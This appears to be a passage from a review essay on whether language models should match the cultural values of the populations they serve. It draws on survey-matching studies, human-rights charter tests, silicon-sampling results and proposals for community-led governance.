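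The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 groups in the United States. For some groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote about themselves. The answers were also too uniform for nearly every group. When they sorted 100 replies into five categories, GPT-4's typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature didn't solve this, because the text turned into nonsense before it became as varied as people's. Prompting with a name typical of the group instead of a label such as "Black man" helped somewhat.

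The models date from 2023 and all the groups were American, but the explanation should apply even more strongly to a society described mostly by outsiders.

A model can also score well by choosing answers near the middle of the scale, since a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. The two models with the highest overall scores in the Ghent study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were the two that tended to do this. Their high scores may be due more to this tendency than to any resemblance to Europeans.

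### When the majority rejects a right

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that only 23% of World Values Survey respondents in Tajikistan said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 91% in New Zealand. A model that matched most respondents in Tajikistan would therefore treat wife-beating as sometimes acceptable.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models whose values are less Western conflict more with human rights. Five models answered WVS questions, and three models judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or a regional charter. The table shows the percentage of answers judged to be violations for four of the models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closer to Western populations than Qwen and BLOOM were.

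| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Arab charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

The researchers conclude that representing more cultures raises the risk of discriminatory answers, but their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4 did best throughout, but GPT-3.5 did about as badly as Qwen on the Universal Declaration and slightly worse than BLOOM on all three regional charters. GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from better training in general. The models also received no country cue, so the test doesn't show how steering affects their answers. Samway and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on that. The models they tested endorsed limits on rights far more readily when told to defend the government.

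The worry is still reasonable in principle, because a model that follows majorities will follow them on everything. An obvious answer is to set a minimum standard that no cue can override. It need not impose Western opinion, since African, Arab and Southeast Asian states have adopted their own charters affirming dignity and equality. The charters differ in emphasis, and the African one gives more weight to collective rights, so they leave room for disagreement about much else. A standard for what a model endorses shouldn't stop it from accurately reporting what Tajiks told the survey.

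### Predicting, advising and speaking for itself

Much of the disagreement about matching disappears once we separate three uses of a model. Take homosexuality, and a user in Jordan, where most people disapprove of it:

- **Predicting what a population thinks.** A researcher asks how Jordanians would answer the survey question. The model should say that most would call homosexuality unjustifiable, and estimate how many wouldn't. Softening the answer would make it wrong.
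- **Advising a person.** A young man in Amman writes that he is gay and asks whether to tell his parents. The model needs to know what Jordanians think, because this affects how his parents may react and what he risks. But the majority's disapproval is no reason to tell him that he is doing something wrong.
- **Speaking in the model's own voice.** A user asks whether the model itself considers homosexuality wrong. No survey of Jordanians can settle what it should reply.

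Survey answers are the right measure only for the first use, which includes playing a typical Jordanian on request. *LLMs and Cultural Values* makes a similar distinction. It treats a closer match as the goal when a prompt asks for a particular culture's perspective. It takes no position on whether a model's answers should vary with the language of the question, since variation can improve the match with local values but makes the model less consistent.

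Even for prediction, a model may not be the best tool. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The average of neighbouring countries' real answers predicted a country's average with an error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is the most direct evidence so far for estimating a country's answers from a neighbour's survey, though European countries have unusually well-surveyed neighbours.

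A user's language or country is a poor guide to that person's values, which is a problem when a model gives advice. Wang gave the models up to 20 facts about each respondent, such as age, education, income and political leaning. Within a country, the typical correlation between a model's answers and the respondent's was still below 0.03. An ordinary statistical model using five characteristics reached only 0.21, so better use of the same facts would help, but not enough to guess someone's values reliably.

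Models already adjust their answers to users without being asked. When Wedgwood and colleagues stated the user's country, the four models' answers moved by 0.15 to 0.17 on average, partly because the language changed too, but came little or no closer to the population's answers. A user who mentions a country while asking for advice may therefore get different advice that reflects neither local opinion nor their own. It seems better for the model to ask users what matters to them than to guess.

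The hardest case is when the model gives its own opinion. If it adopts the local majority's view, it will condemn homosexuality to users in Amman and approve of it to users in Amsterdam, each time presenting their neighbours' opinion as its own. If it gives the same answer everywhere, somebody has to choose that answer, and at present this is usually a company in the United States or China. Describing the disagreement without taking a side avoids some of these problems, but neutrality is also a stance, and it is a bad one on questions such as whether a husband may beat his wife.

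A survey of people's values also can't show how they want a machine to behave. *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out that research on norms has covered how people should treat each other but neglected what users expect of an AI. A devout Muslim, for example, may not want a chatbot to profess Islam. Van Liemt and colleagues asked people whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. In most of the 13 countries, at least 30% said yes, often naming sacred texts, symbols or rituals. These people could find a convincing imitation of local religion worse than a poor one.

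### Letting communities decide

Several researchers therefore propose asking communities what a model should do. *CALMA* (2025) presents a process in which people discuss a model's answers and work out which values it should be judged on, instead of rating it on a researchers' list. Its developers have tried this with two populations as a proof of concept.

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) goes further and proposes that communities write the rules for what counts as correct when systems transcribe their speech, control later uses of their recordings, and be able to withdraw them. Communities could also decide that a system shouldn't recognise some speech at all, for reasons of privacy or custom. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) likewise argues for building technology with communities and not just for them. It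 recommends methods such as "yarning", a style of research conversation that has worked well with Aboriginal communities.

The examples from languages with little text don't address this question directly. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a community-run platform for documenting Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea. The platform gives speakers a say over how their language is recorded, but not over a chatbot's opinions. *LKValues* (2026) is closer in subject because it trains models on Sri Lankan values. Paid annotators checked the scenarios and judged the models' answers, but that is a much smaller role than deciding what the material should contain. The training helped Qwen models substantially but didn't reliably help Aya Expanse.

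Consultation can also miss the people the web misses. Van Liemt and colleagues surveyed 410 Nigerians in English, all of them under 35 according to their published figures. Smaller workshops depend even more on who turns up, and a community's leaders may not speak for its dissenters. The WVS is designed to reach a representative sample, but it has no questions about what a model should say. Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking a random sample of Hausa speakers, in Hausa, how a chatbot should answer someone like the young man in Amman.
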